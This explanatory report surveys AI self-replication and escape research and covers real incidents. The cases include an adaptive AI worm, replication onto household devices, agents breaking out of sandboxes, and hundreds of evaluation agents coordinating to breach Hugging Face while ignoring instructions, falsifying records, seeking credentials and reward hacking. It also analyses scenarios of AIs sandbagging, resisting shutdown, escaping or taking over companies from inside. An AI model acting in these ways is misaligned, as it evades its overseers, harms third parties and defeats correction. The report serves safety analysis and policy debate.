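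*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) described a worm that gets around the shortage of suitable chips. The worm installs its language model only on captured machines with a good enough graphics processor. Copies on weaker machines, such as smart devices, send their prompts to one of those machines and carry out the instructions it returns, so even devices far too small to run the model can help the worm spread.

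The researchers tested the worm on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, including Linux servers, Windows computers and smart devices, in which they had planted weaknesses common in company networks. They ran the test 15 times, for seven days each time, without intervening. On average, the worm took control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, about 62 per cent of the network. The longest chain of copies was seven generations.

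This worm examines each machine and works out an attack for it, trying another if the first fails, whereas the Morris worm was limited to flaws chosen in advance. In the tests, it read published security advisories and used them to exploit three flaws that became public only after its model's training had ended. That is worrying because many organisations take months to install patches. When the WannaCry worm disrupted British hospitals in 2017, a fix for the flaw it used had been available for months.

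The model has open weights and fits on a single graphics processor. Earlier researchers had mostly dismissed such small models as a hacking threat because the models lose track of long tasks and write faulty code. Guan and colleagues argue that the main thing small models lack is specialist knowledge. Their harness supplies that knowledge when the model needs it, divides the work into stages and records what the worm has discovered. The success is therefore partly due to the people who built the harness, and a model that escaped on its own would have to bring or write something similar.

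The worm spread much more slowly than the Morris worm, which reached thousands of machines in a night. It went from one machine to about 21 in a week, doubling roughly every day and a half, though it might have kept growing on a larger network. If a worm depends on captured graphics processors, defenders who find and clean those machines leave the other copies with nothing to direct them. Guan and colleagues point out that no single machine is essential, which is true once the worm holds several.

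The researchers left out anything that would help the worm hide, withheld important details of the harness and informed the Canadian government before publishing. A real attacker would not show this restraint, so the worm's failure to conceal itself is weak evidence of what criminals could build. The worm's success makes the last steps of an escape look more feasible, but it did not have to escape from a company first.

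### Television boxes and smart ovens

In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman, two researchers at Anthropic, concluded in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models might be months away from spreading across household devices. They based this on three main experiments, none of which was a complete demonstration.

In one test, a model with 9 billion weights had to get a language model running on nine types of unfamiliar hardware, and it succeeded on eight. In another, the researchers split a 26-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 Android television boxes. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that each box cost about $55 and had 4 gigabytes of memory, too little for one box to hold the whole model.

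Together, the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second (a token is about three-quarters of an average English word). At that speed, a reply of 1,000 tokens takes 43 minutes. If an agent needed 50 such replies to take over its next device, each takeover would take a day and a half. Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator of this kind to take days to double. Even at that rate, a population that started with one device and doubled every three days would reach a million in two months, if nobody removed any and there were enough vulnerable devices.

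The third experiment came closest to self-replication. Zhou and Freeman set up eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices and told an agent on one of them to spread to the rest and start a working model on each. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. No other open-weight model they tested completed the full chain of steps. Models with 30 billion weights or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them.

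In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (2026), the technology writer Adrian Saxton describes a simpler kind of mistake that he ran into at home. He gave a model with 1 billion weights a list of three devices to control, and it tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and didn't exist. His model was much smaller than those Anthropic tested, but larger models also make mistakes when a task has many steps.

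Nolan reports that when small models left notes for later copies, success at the setup task rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to as much as 84 per cent in later ones. A population of weak models might therefore get better at spreading without anyone retraining them.

*Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (The Dispute Index, 2026) describes two large simplifications in the third experiment. The imitation devices accepted connections without a login, which Zhou and Freeman say makes their result an upper bound on success in the real world. The model directing the spread, GLM-5.2, also ran on a separate server because the devices were too small for it. It set up other models on the devices but stayed where it was, much as Claude did in Palisade's test, so cutting off that one server would have stopped the spread.

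Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the operating system Rocky Linux, wrote that the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and still failed to demonstrate what its headline claimed. He objected that the researchers' own software had started the programs, that the instructions had told them to spread and that the machines had no login. The first and last objections are good reasons not to call the result a working replicator, and Zhou and Freeman themselves wrote, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". The objection about instructions is weaker, since a criminal could give the same ones, but it does count against treating the experiment as evidence that a model would decide to spread by itself.

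Zhou and Freeman roughly estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if the models keep improving at their past rate. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes that Zhou and Freeman had removed some security steps from the tests, so a small model that reached GLM-5.2's level would have passed only the simplified test and would still have to get into password-protected devices.

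### From a test network to a real escape

None of these experiments involved stealing a leading company's guarded weights. The Qwen models had their own weights on the same computer, and the Claude and GPT models copied another model's weights. RepliBench tested whether models could take weights out, but only under simple security. For a model that a company keeps private, stealing the weights may be the hardest step, and it comes before everything that Palisade, Guan and colleagues, and Anthropic tested.

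The researchers also supplied the vulnerable computers, so an agent always had a target within reach. The success rates do not show how much this matters, because a population of copies grows only if each copy makes more than one new copy, on average, before somebody removes it. That average is the number of attempts a copy gets multiplied by its chance of success at each. At Qwen3.6-27B's rate of 33 per cent, a copy needs more than three attempts. At 6 per cent, the rate in Palisade's third link with the largest Qwen model, it needs 17. On the internet, an agent might search for days to find a vulnerable machine with the right chips, and every search gives defenders another chance to spot it.

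Active defenders would probably lower both numbers. Nobody was monitoring Palisade's targets, whereas a security team that noticed an unexpected transfer could disconnect the machine before it finished. It is unclear how much difference this would make, because the result of a test against a vigilant human team would also depend on the team's skill. But better models could reduce the obstacles by finding targets faster and needing fewer attempts.

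Finally, the instructions in these tests gave the model the goal of replicating, a rough breakdown of the task, and a way to tell when it had finished. A model that left its company unprompted would have to set itself that goal and keep pursuing it through many failures. Agents have broken out of their test systems without being told to, but an agent can do this to complete an assigned task without having any interest in copying itself.

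### Whether frontier models are too large to spread

The sceptics' best technical argument is that any model capable enough to escape is too large to spread. Nolan reports that people believe some frontier models have more than 5 trillion weights. At one byte each, that is about 42 times as much data as Palisade's agents had to move. Unlike an ordinary worm, a model of that size can run only in a data centre, and the owners of data centres watch their chips closely because the chips are expensive.

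Smaller models are getting better at copying themselves. Qwen3.5-35B never produced a working copy in Palisade's test, but its successor of the same size did so in 13 per cent of runs. Qwen3.6-27B did better than a model more than four times its size and matched GPT-5.4. It runs on a single A100, an older data-centre chip that costs $1 to $2 an hour to rent, and Air and colleagues expect models of its size to fit on the best gaming chips. A common argument is that, if this continues, ordinary hardware will be able to run models that can replicate, even if it can never run the largest models.

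Small models may keep improving without catching up with defenders, though. By the time a small model on a home computer can hack as well as today's best models, companies may be using much stronger ones to find and repair flaws. The small model would then be most dangerous to the many people who don't get those repairs. Owners of cheap television boxes seldom update the software, and some manufacturers never provide updates.

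Air and colleagues suggest that a frontier system might also get around the problem by training a smaller model to imitate it, or installing an existing one, and sending that out instead. This seems technically plausible, and the Claude runs show that installing another model is feasible. But the system would then rely on a weaker agent that might not share its aims, roughly as its own company relies on a system that might not share the company's. It might therefore stay on the company's chips, where it can run at full strength.

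The size argument is therefore stronger against frontier models escaping than against AI-driven worms. An open-weight model with 27 billion weights doesn't need to escape, because anyone can already download it. If one spreads, a person probably released it. Size makes a frontier model hard to move the first time and makes each further copy expensive, but it doesn't prevent one copy from running in a rented data centre and paying its bills.

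### How company safety rules came to treat replication

Long before any model came close to copying itself, people treated self-replication as a line that AI must not cross. The Asilomar principles, which thousands of researchers and business leaders endorsed in 2017, called for strict controls on AI systems designed to copy or improve themselves in ways that could get out of hand. In 2023, AI companies began publishing safety frameworks that listed the abilities they would watch for, including self-replication, and the precautions they would take if a model had them.

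Air and colleagues describe how Anthropic and OpenAI later reduced the role of autonomous replication in their safety policies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy at first listed it among the abilities that would require "ASL-3" safeguards, a stricter level of security. In the 2024 version, replication became a "checkpoint" that did not by itself require those safeguards. The 2026 version left it out of the ASL-3 thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework once tracked replication as a danger that could delay a model's release. In 2025 OpenAI moved it to a research category, which does not delay releases.

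There is a reasonable case for these changes. METR, which had studied rogue replication in detail, also gave it a lower priority than other threats. A copy of a harmless model is mostly a nuisance, so a company may do better to base its limits on what a model could do after spreading, such as helping people make weapons. Small open-weight models can already copy themselves in tests, so the ability would be publicly available even if a company withheld its own model for this reason alone.

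Still, both companies relaxed their rules over roughly the same period in which success on AISI's tests rose from 5 to 60 per cent. A threshold is most useful while models are still below it, and dropping one as they approach makes it look as though the company would have found it inconvenient. The argument about open-weight models is also incomplete, because a frontier model that could replicate would be much more capable than Qwen3.6-27B and, unlike Qwen, is not available for criminals to download.

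For such a model, the security around the weights matters more than the name of the category. To copy itself, a model must first read the file that holds its weights, so a company that blocks this access prevents replication however skilled the model is at the later steps. A company that no longer treats replication as a reason to delay a release therefore relies on that security more than before.

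## 2025 and 2026: AI agents that broke out of their test systems

In nearly all of the replication tests, researchers told the models to spread. Agents have also broken out of test systems, or gone further than anyone asked, without that instruction. Most of the evidence comes from the companies that ran the agents, which know best what happened on their machines but also have an interest in how the incidents are described.

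### ROME, Mythos and the GitHub post

*Let It Flow* (2025) reports that early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall alerted developers to suspicious traffic from the servers where they were training ROME, a model for agents. Some of the traffic looked like attempts to reach other machines on the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining. The developers first suspected a badly configured network or an outside intruder, but the alerts kept coming back, and their times matched episodes in which the agent was running code.

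The agent had diverted chips from its own training to mining cryptocurrency. It also once opened a connection to an outside computer that could have let somebody get around the firewall. Nobody had asked it to do these things, and its tasks didn't require them. This is the closest real case to the resource-seeking that Omohundro predicted, but the evidence is thin. The developers don't report how much ROME mined, where the coins went or what reasoning led to the mining. An agent tries many actions during training, and a model trained on a lot of text about mining software might start running some without any plan for the money. The developers responded by adding training examples in which an agent has a similar opportunity to misbehave but acts safely.

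According to the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, a safety document that Anthropic published in April 2026, a simulated user told an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model to try to escape from a secured computer and send a message to the researcher running the test. The computer was supposed to reach only a few online services, but the model found a way to get broad internet access and emailed the researcher, Sam Bowman, who was in a park at the time.

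Up to this point, the model had done what the test asked. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* reports that the model then posted details of its method on public websites, which nobody had requested. An AI planning to escape would have good reason to keep its method secret, so this looks more like overeagerness than an escape attempt. Posting the method was still dangerous because other people could have used it. According to the system card, the model did not show any ability to reach its own weights.

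In the third case, a model got around its sandbox's restrictions to follow a contest's rules instead of OpenAI's instructions. OpenAI had designed the model to work alone for long periods, and it had already disproved a famous conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a test based on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The model instead followed the contest's rules, which require entrants to submit results on GitHub, a public website for sharing code. Its sandbox blocked this, so the model spent an hour looking for a flaw, found one and posted its entry. OpenAI soon withdrew the entry, but other contestants had already seen it, and several later records used its idea. One of those came from Anthropic's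 Opus 4.7, which credited the OpenAI model.

Earlier models had given up on the GitHub step when they met the same barrier. In another task, the new model disguised a login credential so a security scanner would not recognise it. OpenAI paused internal use of the model, added a monitor that checks whole sessions instead of single actions, and then restored limited access. It reported seeing no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

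That statement appeared on 20 July 2026, the same day OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to a break-in at Hugging Face. The statement is consistent with the break-in because OpenAI had focused its monitoring on models its staff used for work, and the break-in came from a test.

### A test with impossible tasks

The test was ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can break into software. Each of its 898 tasks gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must use to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are impossible, because not every flaw gives an attacker enough control. They did not mean to include impossible tasks, but these are hard to identify in advance.

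Two accounts of what followed came out on 26 August 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, examined why the agents acted as they did and how they worked together. OpenAI's technical report covered a longer period, including the company's response.

OpenAI wanted to know the most its models could do, so it ran ExploitGym without the filters that stop its products from helping with dangerous hacking. It also left out its products' standing instructions and the second model that reviews risky actions. An unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, ran about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use, ran the rest.

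The agents ran in separate sandboxes with no direct internet access, but they could install software from Artifactory, a package store on OpenAI's internal network. They all used the same store, and each could leave traces there that the others could read.

### From a message board to an attack

Agents had been leaving each other messages in Artifactory since May. The first came from an agent that could not get a file it needed for its task in a training run: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" In late June, agents gained administrator control of Artifactory, and on 4 July their traffic crashed it. OpenAI replaced it with a clean copy, which wiped the messages, and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

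Late the next evening, an agent that later called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task, started a new message board, which most agents ended up using. The agent had decided that its task was impossible and wanted ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but by 13 July about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up work, set up mailboxes and invented rules for vetoing each other's plans. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically.

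Within hours, the agents had also worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents could have submitted those flags and got a perfect score. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check the transcripts of their reasoning and actions and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. Hundreds of agents therefore spent days trying to defeat this check, which OpenAI had not set up.

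One agent coordinated much of this work. It had the same task as PHASEONE10841 but far more computing budget left, and it took over PHASEONE10841's notes and handed out hundreds of assignments. Some agents tried to replace the programs they had to attack with easier versions. Others tried to find out how the scorer worked, and began to consider whether Hugging Face, which hosts data as well as models, held records of earlier runs that would show how.

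On 9 July, the agents took over a sandbox that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, had left open to the internet, and used it to get online more easily. The next day one agent found working Hugging Face logins that users had accidentally made public, and posted them to the board. Early on 11 July the same agent got a Hugging Face server to reveal internal files. By that afternoon another agent was running its own commands there, and agents were leaving their other projects to join in. About 700 agents took part in total, including more than 90 per cent of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack.

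The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, collected passwords and keys for its internal systems, and downloaded four private collections of its source code. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped at the same time. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but suspect that some outside process ended the runs. The remaining agents carried on, though they coordinated less well, until Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July.

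### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, which did not yet know that its own agents were the intruder, asked Hugging Face as a customer whether any of its data had been affected.

OpenAI discovered its role in the Hugging Face break-in while responding to a different one. On 19 July, agents working on ExploitGym got from Artifactory into part of OpenAI's own cloud systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. That tool had already raised an alert about unusual activity, and responders stopped the tests the same day. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in to its systems. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

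OpenAI had missed earlier chances to intervene, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to ExploitGym agents using Artifactory to move around the network, but they decided the test could continue. A week later, the agents crashed the store. OpenAI says its incident-response leaders did not see the significance of the messages at the time.

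These warnings suggest that someone could have foreseen the attack. They also make the attack weak evidence of what agents could do against an attentive company. OpenAI says the monitoring it has added since would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly, but OpenAI built the monitoring knowing exactly what had happened.

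### The limits of the investigation

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and a copy of the main message board. OpenAI limited the investigation to 26 June through 13 July, which excluded the earlier incidents in training and the later break-in at OpenAI itself. Almost all the transcripts came from the last week of that period. The investigators could not question the research model because OpenAI had blocked access to it. OpenAI could also remove confidential material from their report, but the investigators say nothing important to their conclusions was missing except where they noted it.

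The investigators could not have read so much text themselves in six days, so they gave most of it to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. These agents made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One summary did not make clear that an agent had been deceptive when it gave a malicious change to Hugging Face's code an innocent-looking label. The investigators saw no sign that the model had lied to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed. About 7 per cent of the agents had also falsified small parts of their own records.

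The findings about what the agents did are better supported than the findings about why they did it. Hugging Face and OpenAI could check the break-in against their own computers' logs, but almost all the findings about motive come from one model's reading of transcripts.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI has not published the instructions it gave the agents. But Wijk and colleagues report that the instructions made it clear that an agent should use only the specified flaw and would fail if it did anything else.

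### How far the agents got towards an escape

The agents stopped treating their instructions as binding. One wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", and many others recognised that the attack was outside their task. They also broke out of their environment.

The agents controlled Hugging Face's servers, the Modal customer's sandbox and someone's account on a third service for only a few days. They used these to relay requests, store files and get further into Hugging Face's systems. On some of the servers they left a small program that checked for new commands every few seconds. Neither report describes an agent running a model on any of these machines or mentions agents earning or stealing money.

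Neither report contains evidence that a model's weights left OpenAI, but this does not show that they stayed there. Wijk and colleagues did not examine OpenAI's systems after 13 July, and agents gained administrator control of part of its cloud on 19 July. OpenAI's report describes that break-in but does not say whether the agents could have reached any weights. It seems unlikely that they took any, because none of the activity in either report was directed at doing so and the files would have been very large. A statement from OpenAI that it had checked would be stronger evidence than this inference.

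No agent survived on its own. Each depended on OpenAI's servers for every step it took, and when the coordinators' runs ended, most of the attack's organisation ended too. But on 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found key material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used it to regain administrator access. To prevent this, OpenAI would have had to remove what the earlier agents left behind as well as stop them. A company that checks only for running copies could miss such material.

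### The agents wanted to pass

According to the argument from instrumental goals, a capable agent will seek resources and protect itself. The agents in July did a lot to seek resources but surprisingly little to protect themselves.

Wijk and colleagues had their analysis agents sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during the peak hour for recruitment. Most gave more than one reason. The investigators did not have time to check the sorting carefully.

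| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or get access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of other runs | 89 |
| To obtain shared machines or credentials | 66 |
| To explore an opportunity | 44 |
| Another agent had assigned the work | 25 |
| To reset the program they had to attack | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

The two reports differ slightly on the main reason the agents attacked the company. OpenAI says the agents were trying to find the answers online. Wijk and colleagues concluded that about 60 per cent were mainly trying to understand the scorer, and about 30 per cent were mainly looking for solutions or other agents' records. They told Forlini that by then the agents could already generate every answer. In both accounts, the agents were trying to improve their chances of passing a test.

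The 66 agents that sought machines or credentials are the best evidence here for instrumental convergence. They often had no specific use for the access and just expected that more of it would help. The agent that first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers reasoned that it might find old records of its task, that it had budget to spare, and that it could help the other agents.

But agents also gave up their own runs to help the rest. Some of the group's experiments were likely to crash the agent that tried them, so recruiters looked for volunteers with little budget left or no hope of passing. One volunteer had plenty of budget but thought the scorer would fail it anyway, and reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Others hesitated, mostly because they would lose their chance to pass if their run ended. This behaviour is poor evidence for a drive towards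 self-preservation. It fits Bostrom's narrower claim better, since he expected a copy to care little about its own survival if others with the same goal carried on.

Some agents objected to the attack or to parts of it. One recognised it as malicious and stayed out of it. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher from a hacked account, saying this would manipulate a real person, and the agent that had proposed the plan dropped it. Such objections rarely made much difference. One agent accepted that the attack was outside its task but added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators found no agent in any of the transcripts that tried to tell a human what was going on, though they found between three and six that considered it.

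The agents often thought about how to get past automated checks but seldom about hiding from people. That is reassuring about these agents, because an AI that meant to leave its company for good would have to worry about people most of all. But a future agent could put as much effort into fooling human investigators as these agents put into getting past automated checks.

### What the training had rewarded

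OpenAI reviewed the research model's training and found that the training had sometimes rewarded the kind of behaviour that led to the attack. Much of this training was reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. A model may therefore learn to earn the reward without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking.

In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It used a flaw in the setup to access the original and copied it, and the training system rewarded it for a perfect answer. In another task, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, but the page had no option for setting one. The agent gave itself full control of the computer, used that to change the time, and was also rewarded.

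OpenAI found that cheating and attempts to probe surrounding systems both became more common over the training runs it examined. The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed roughly level, but more serious cases, such as agents passing on data they should not have shared, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks this resulted from training in which agents had an official tool for working together, where they learned that collaboration was useful and kept doing it when the tool was missing.

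These findings bear on the disagreement between Cotra and Turner about what training produces. The agents had the right answer but spent days worrying about the scorer, much like Cotra's model that plays the training game. Turner's account also fits, because the rewards seem to have strengthened a habit of looking for ways around obstacles. The attack doesn't show the last stage of Cotra's argument, in which a model permanently takes control of its ratings, because these agents were trying to get past only one scorer.

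The test conditions also mattered a great deal. OpenAI found that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board were among the 198 that no model had ever solved, which make up only 22 per cent of the test. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer they worked. When OpenAI later ran ExploitGym with the instructions and software from its coding product, the models' tendency to attack other systems fell to less than a hundredth of its earlier level. This result is preliminary and comes from the company's own experiments. If it holds, ordinary precautions would have prevented most of the trouble, but a hundredth of the risk is still a lot when a company starts tens of thousands of agents at once.

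### How far the agents influenced each other

It's hard to tell how much the agents influenced one another. More than 90 per cent of those on the message board joined in, but most had found it while looking for a way to cheat, so they may have joined in more because they were already willing to cheat than because of peer pressure.

There are signs, though, that the agents influenced one another. Wijk and colleagues found that only about 20 per cent of the agents on the board were taking part before one of them showed that it could read files on a Hugging Face server. Most of the others joined within hours. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work from the main coordinator, directly or through other agents. One agent had promised to run an experiment that was likely to ruin its own chances of passing, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another pressed it to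 keep its promise, arguing that it could no longer pass anyway and that the result would help hundreds of others, and the first agent appears to have agreed.

The attack suggests that a company can't judge a large group of agents by testing each agent alone. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. Crawley and Tanaka reached a similar conclusion from their theory of how groups of agents grow. In July the agents also encouraged each other to break rules, which a test of a single agent would miss.

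### A warning, or a badly built sandbox

The investigation left Cotra more worried. She had assumed that a few agents had broken out separately, but found hundreds working together on projects that outlasted any one of them. She considers the attack a major warning, and perhaps the last clear one, because later agents might hide their activity better. Most of all, she fears that agents like these could take over an AI company from within.

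In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport says that people have read far too much into agents breaking out of their test systems. An agent, he says, is only a simple program running in a loop. He argues that if a company lets that loop run for days with powerful tools and no supervision, the agent will of course do things nobody intended. He blames the companies for running such loops at all and wants regulators to hold them strictly liable for the damage. For cybersecurity work, he prefers a person to consult the model and decide what to do with its advice.

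Newport also distrusts the quotations. Studies have found that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer. Models are also trained on a lot of science fiction about rebellious machines, and may imitate it when a prompt says that they are AI systems. He thinks it is close to malpractice to present selected dramatic lines as evidence of a malicious mind.

This warning is fair for remarks such as "OH MY GOD!", which one agent wrote on finding the message board. It applies less well to the main findings, because Hugging Face lost its passwords and source code whatever the agents wrote about it. The transcripts also help explain why agents that already had the right flags kept working for days. They make sense if the agents were acting on a mistaken belief about the scorer, whether or not anything in the model resembles a human belief. On 1 September, Newport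 corrected part of his own account. He had first described the swarm as a few programs handing out subtasks, which is how commercial coding agents work, but OpenAI had been running many hundreds of independent ones.

Other critics have focused on the sandbox. A reader replying to Newport doubted that OpenAI had repeatedly given agents impossible tasks and a shared store they could all write to by accident, and suspected that somebody had expected this result. Neither report contains evidence of that, but the complaint about the design is a good one. OpenAI trained a model to persist and collaborate, gave it impossible tasks, and connected thousands of copies to one service. Vishal Misra commented that the agents did what they had been trained to do, which is close to OpenAI's own findings about the training.

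A weak sandbox doesn't fully explain the attack. The agents got through Artifactory partly by finding flaws that its maker didn't know about, and then broke into a company that had nothing to do with OpenAI's sandbox. According to Axios, Anthropic and Meta have also reported that their models hacked real systems during testing, so the problem isn't limited to OpenAI.

The two sides disagree mainly about what comes next, not about the July attack. If agents break out only when companies isolate them badly and don't monitor them, then breaking out is the default in the sense that it happens without precautions, and Newport's remedy is sensible. Cotra worries that companies will keep giving agents more freedom while the precautions get harder to maintain. The July attack can't show whether that will happen, because OpenAI had so few of the obvious precautions in place.

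### OpenAI's pauses and what changed

OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, and about a week later Axios reported that the company was still holding back some work, including the release of its next model, Astra.

In its August report, OpenAI promised stricter isolation for risky tests, with several independent barriers between an agent and the internet. It also extended its monitoring of agents' reasoning to training and testing. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign, and staff are supposed to pause the work if they cannot rule out a real problem within another 30. An hour would have been fast enough in July, when more than 11 hours passed between the first leak of internal files from a Hugging Face server and the first command that an agent ran on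 one.

OpenAI also cut off its riskiest tests from the internet, including indirect routes, except for a service that supplies stored copies of web pages. It is developing tools that use its own models to look for holes in the barriers. It plans to set thresholds for bad behaviour during reinforcement learning so that staff know when to step in, and to check models for such behaviour throughout development, including models it uses only internally.

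Another planned tool would let staff find and halt tests anywhere in the company. Halting a test should stop its agent even if the agent is sending commands to outside computers, but it would not stop a copy running elsewhere. Staff would normally have to give the order, and in July OpenAI did not decide to stop the tests until eight days after the agents ran their first command on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test if nobody responds to an alert.

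Less than four weeks after OpenAI published these plans, a research model gained limited access to the internet despite the changes the company had already made. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. This pause was broader than the earlier ones even though the incident was much smaller, which shows that the company had become more willing to stop work.

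## 2025 and 2026: whether an AI would leave its company or take it over from inside

The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's servers throughout. An AI with longer-term aims might also do better to stay with its company, because AI companies have the best chips, the electricity to run them and staff who keep training better models. If it wanted power, it might gain more by taking over the company from inside than by escaping with a copy of itself.

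### What an AI would give up by leaving

Compute is the largest thing an AI would lose by leaving its company. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025, a fictional company called OpenBrain runs 250,000 copies of its model on 6 per cent of its compute in June 2027. An AI that secretly used a thousandth of OpenBrain's compute could run about 4,200 copies, whereas an escaped model with 640 rented or stolen chips might run ten. The real gap could be smaller, because researchers are usually short of chips and somebody might notice that some were missing.

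An escaped AI would also lose access to newer models. In *Ajeya Cotra*, a Dwarkesh Podcast interview about the Hugging Face attack, Cotra said that frontier models are in the best possible place to gain power, because an employee's login might be enough to start new agents on an enormous pool of chips. Whenever the company finished training a better model, agents already inside could try to recruit it. An escaped AI would fall further behind unless it broke back in to do the same.

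An AI that stayed inside its company would also avoid the hardest step of an escape, stealing its own weights. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic and OpenAI make this harder by requiring two people to approve any access to a model's weights. An AI that stays may never need that access, because it can send requests to the servers that already run the model, as the company's staff do.

The main drawback of staying is that the company can switch off its own machines. The risks of detection are harder to compare. An escaping model has to complete one conspicuous transfer, after which the company can no longer watch it. A model that stays leaves traces in the company's logs and bills for as long as it runs, but thousands of legitimate agents leave similar traces.

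A third possibility is that the AI hides no copies, does its assigned work well and gains influence as people come to rely on it.

| | Escape with the weights | Run hidden copies inside | Do the job and gain influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Whatever it can rent, steal or earn | A small share of the company's | A large share, with permission |
| Risk of detection | High during the transfer, then lower unless it commits crimes to pay for chips | Constant, but ordinary agent traffic gives some cover | Low for each act, though tests may reveal its aims |
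| Access to newer models | None, unless it breaks back in | Possible, if it can reach them | It may help to train them |
| Ease of shutdown | Hard once several copies exist | Easy if the company finds every copy | Easy in principle, but expensive for a company that depends on it |

An AI that stayed inside its company would have more compute and better access to newer models, but one that left would be harder to shut down. Its choice would depend heavily on how likely it thought the company was to try. The fictional AIs in the best-known scenarios choose differently largely for this reason.

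### Agent-4 stays and Sable leaves

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's safety team finds in January 2027 that a model called Agent-2 could probably survive outside the company if it escaped and wanted to. Agent-2 never tries to escape, but Chinese spies steal its weights in February, making it the first model to leave OpenBrain.

Agent-4, the dangerous model, arrives in September. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of it at about 50 times human thinking speed. Its training rewarded success much more than honesty, and the copies' collective goals are to keep doing research, gain influence and avoid a shutdown. The copies treat OpenBrain's rules roughly as a profit-seeking chief executive treats regulations.

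Agent-4 doesn't try to escape, because as long as it seems trustworthy, OpenBrain will keep giving it more responsibility, including for the company's cybersecurity and the design of its successor, Agent-5. Agent-4 plans to make Agent-5 loyal to itself instead of to the company. Researchers become suspicious when they add random noise to copies of Agent-4 and the copies get better at some safety research, which suggests Agent-4 had been doing it badly on purpose. The scenario has two endings, one in which OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4 and the AIs eventually take over, and another in which it shuts Agent-4 down.

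In the story, individual copies of Agent-4 don't mind being switched off, but the group tries to preserve itself. That detail now looks perceptive, because some of the agents in July 2026 gave up their own runs to help the others. However, those agents were trying to pass a test, and there is no sign that they wanted lasting influence.

In AI Futures Project's later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), Agent-4 responds differently to the threat of a shutdown. It sees the shutdown coming and prepares to leave, but treats copying out its own weights as a last resort because it would have little compute, no powerful allies and no excuse if OpenBrain caught it. Instead, it uses its role in running OpenBrain's security to let the next Chinese attempt to steal it succeed. It then makes a deal with the Chinese company's own model, which already runs most of that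 company.

When the Chinese company also freezes Agent-4, Agent-4 copies itself to cryptocurrency farms and small cloud providers. Later it posts its weights publicly and offers its services to dozens of governments, which have the data centres it lacks. This is a more believable escape than one in which a model runs on stolen chips, because the model gets its compute from somebody who wants to run it.

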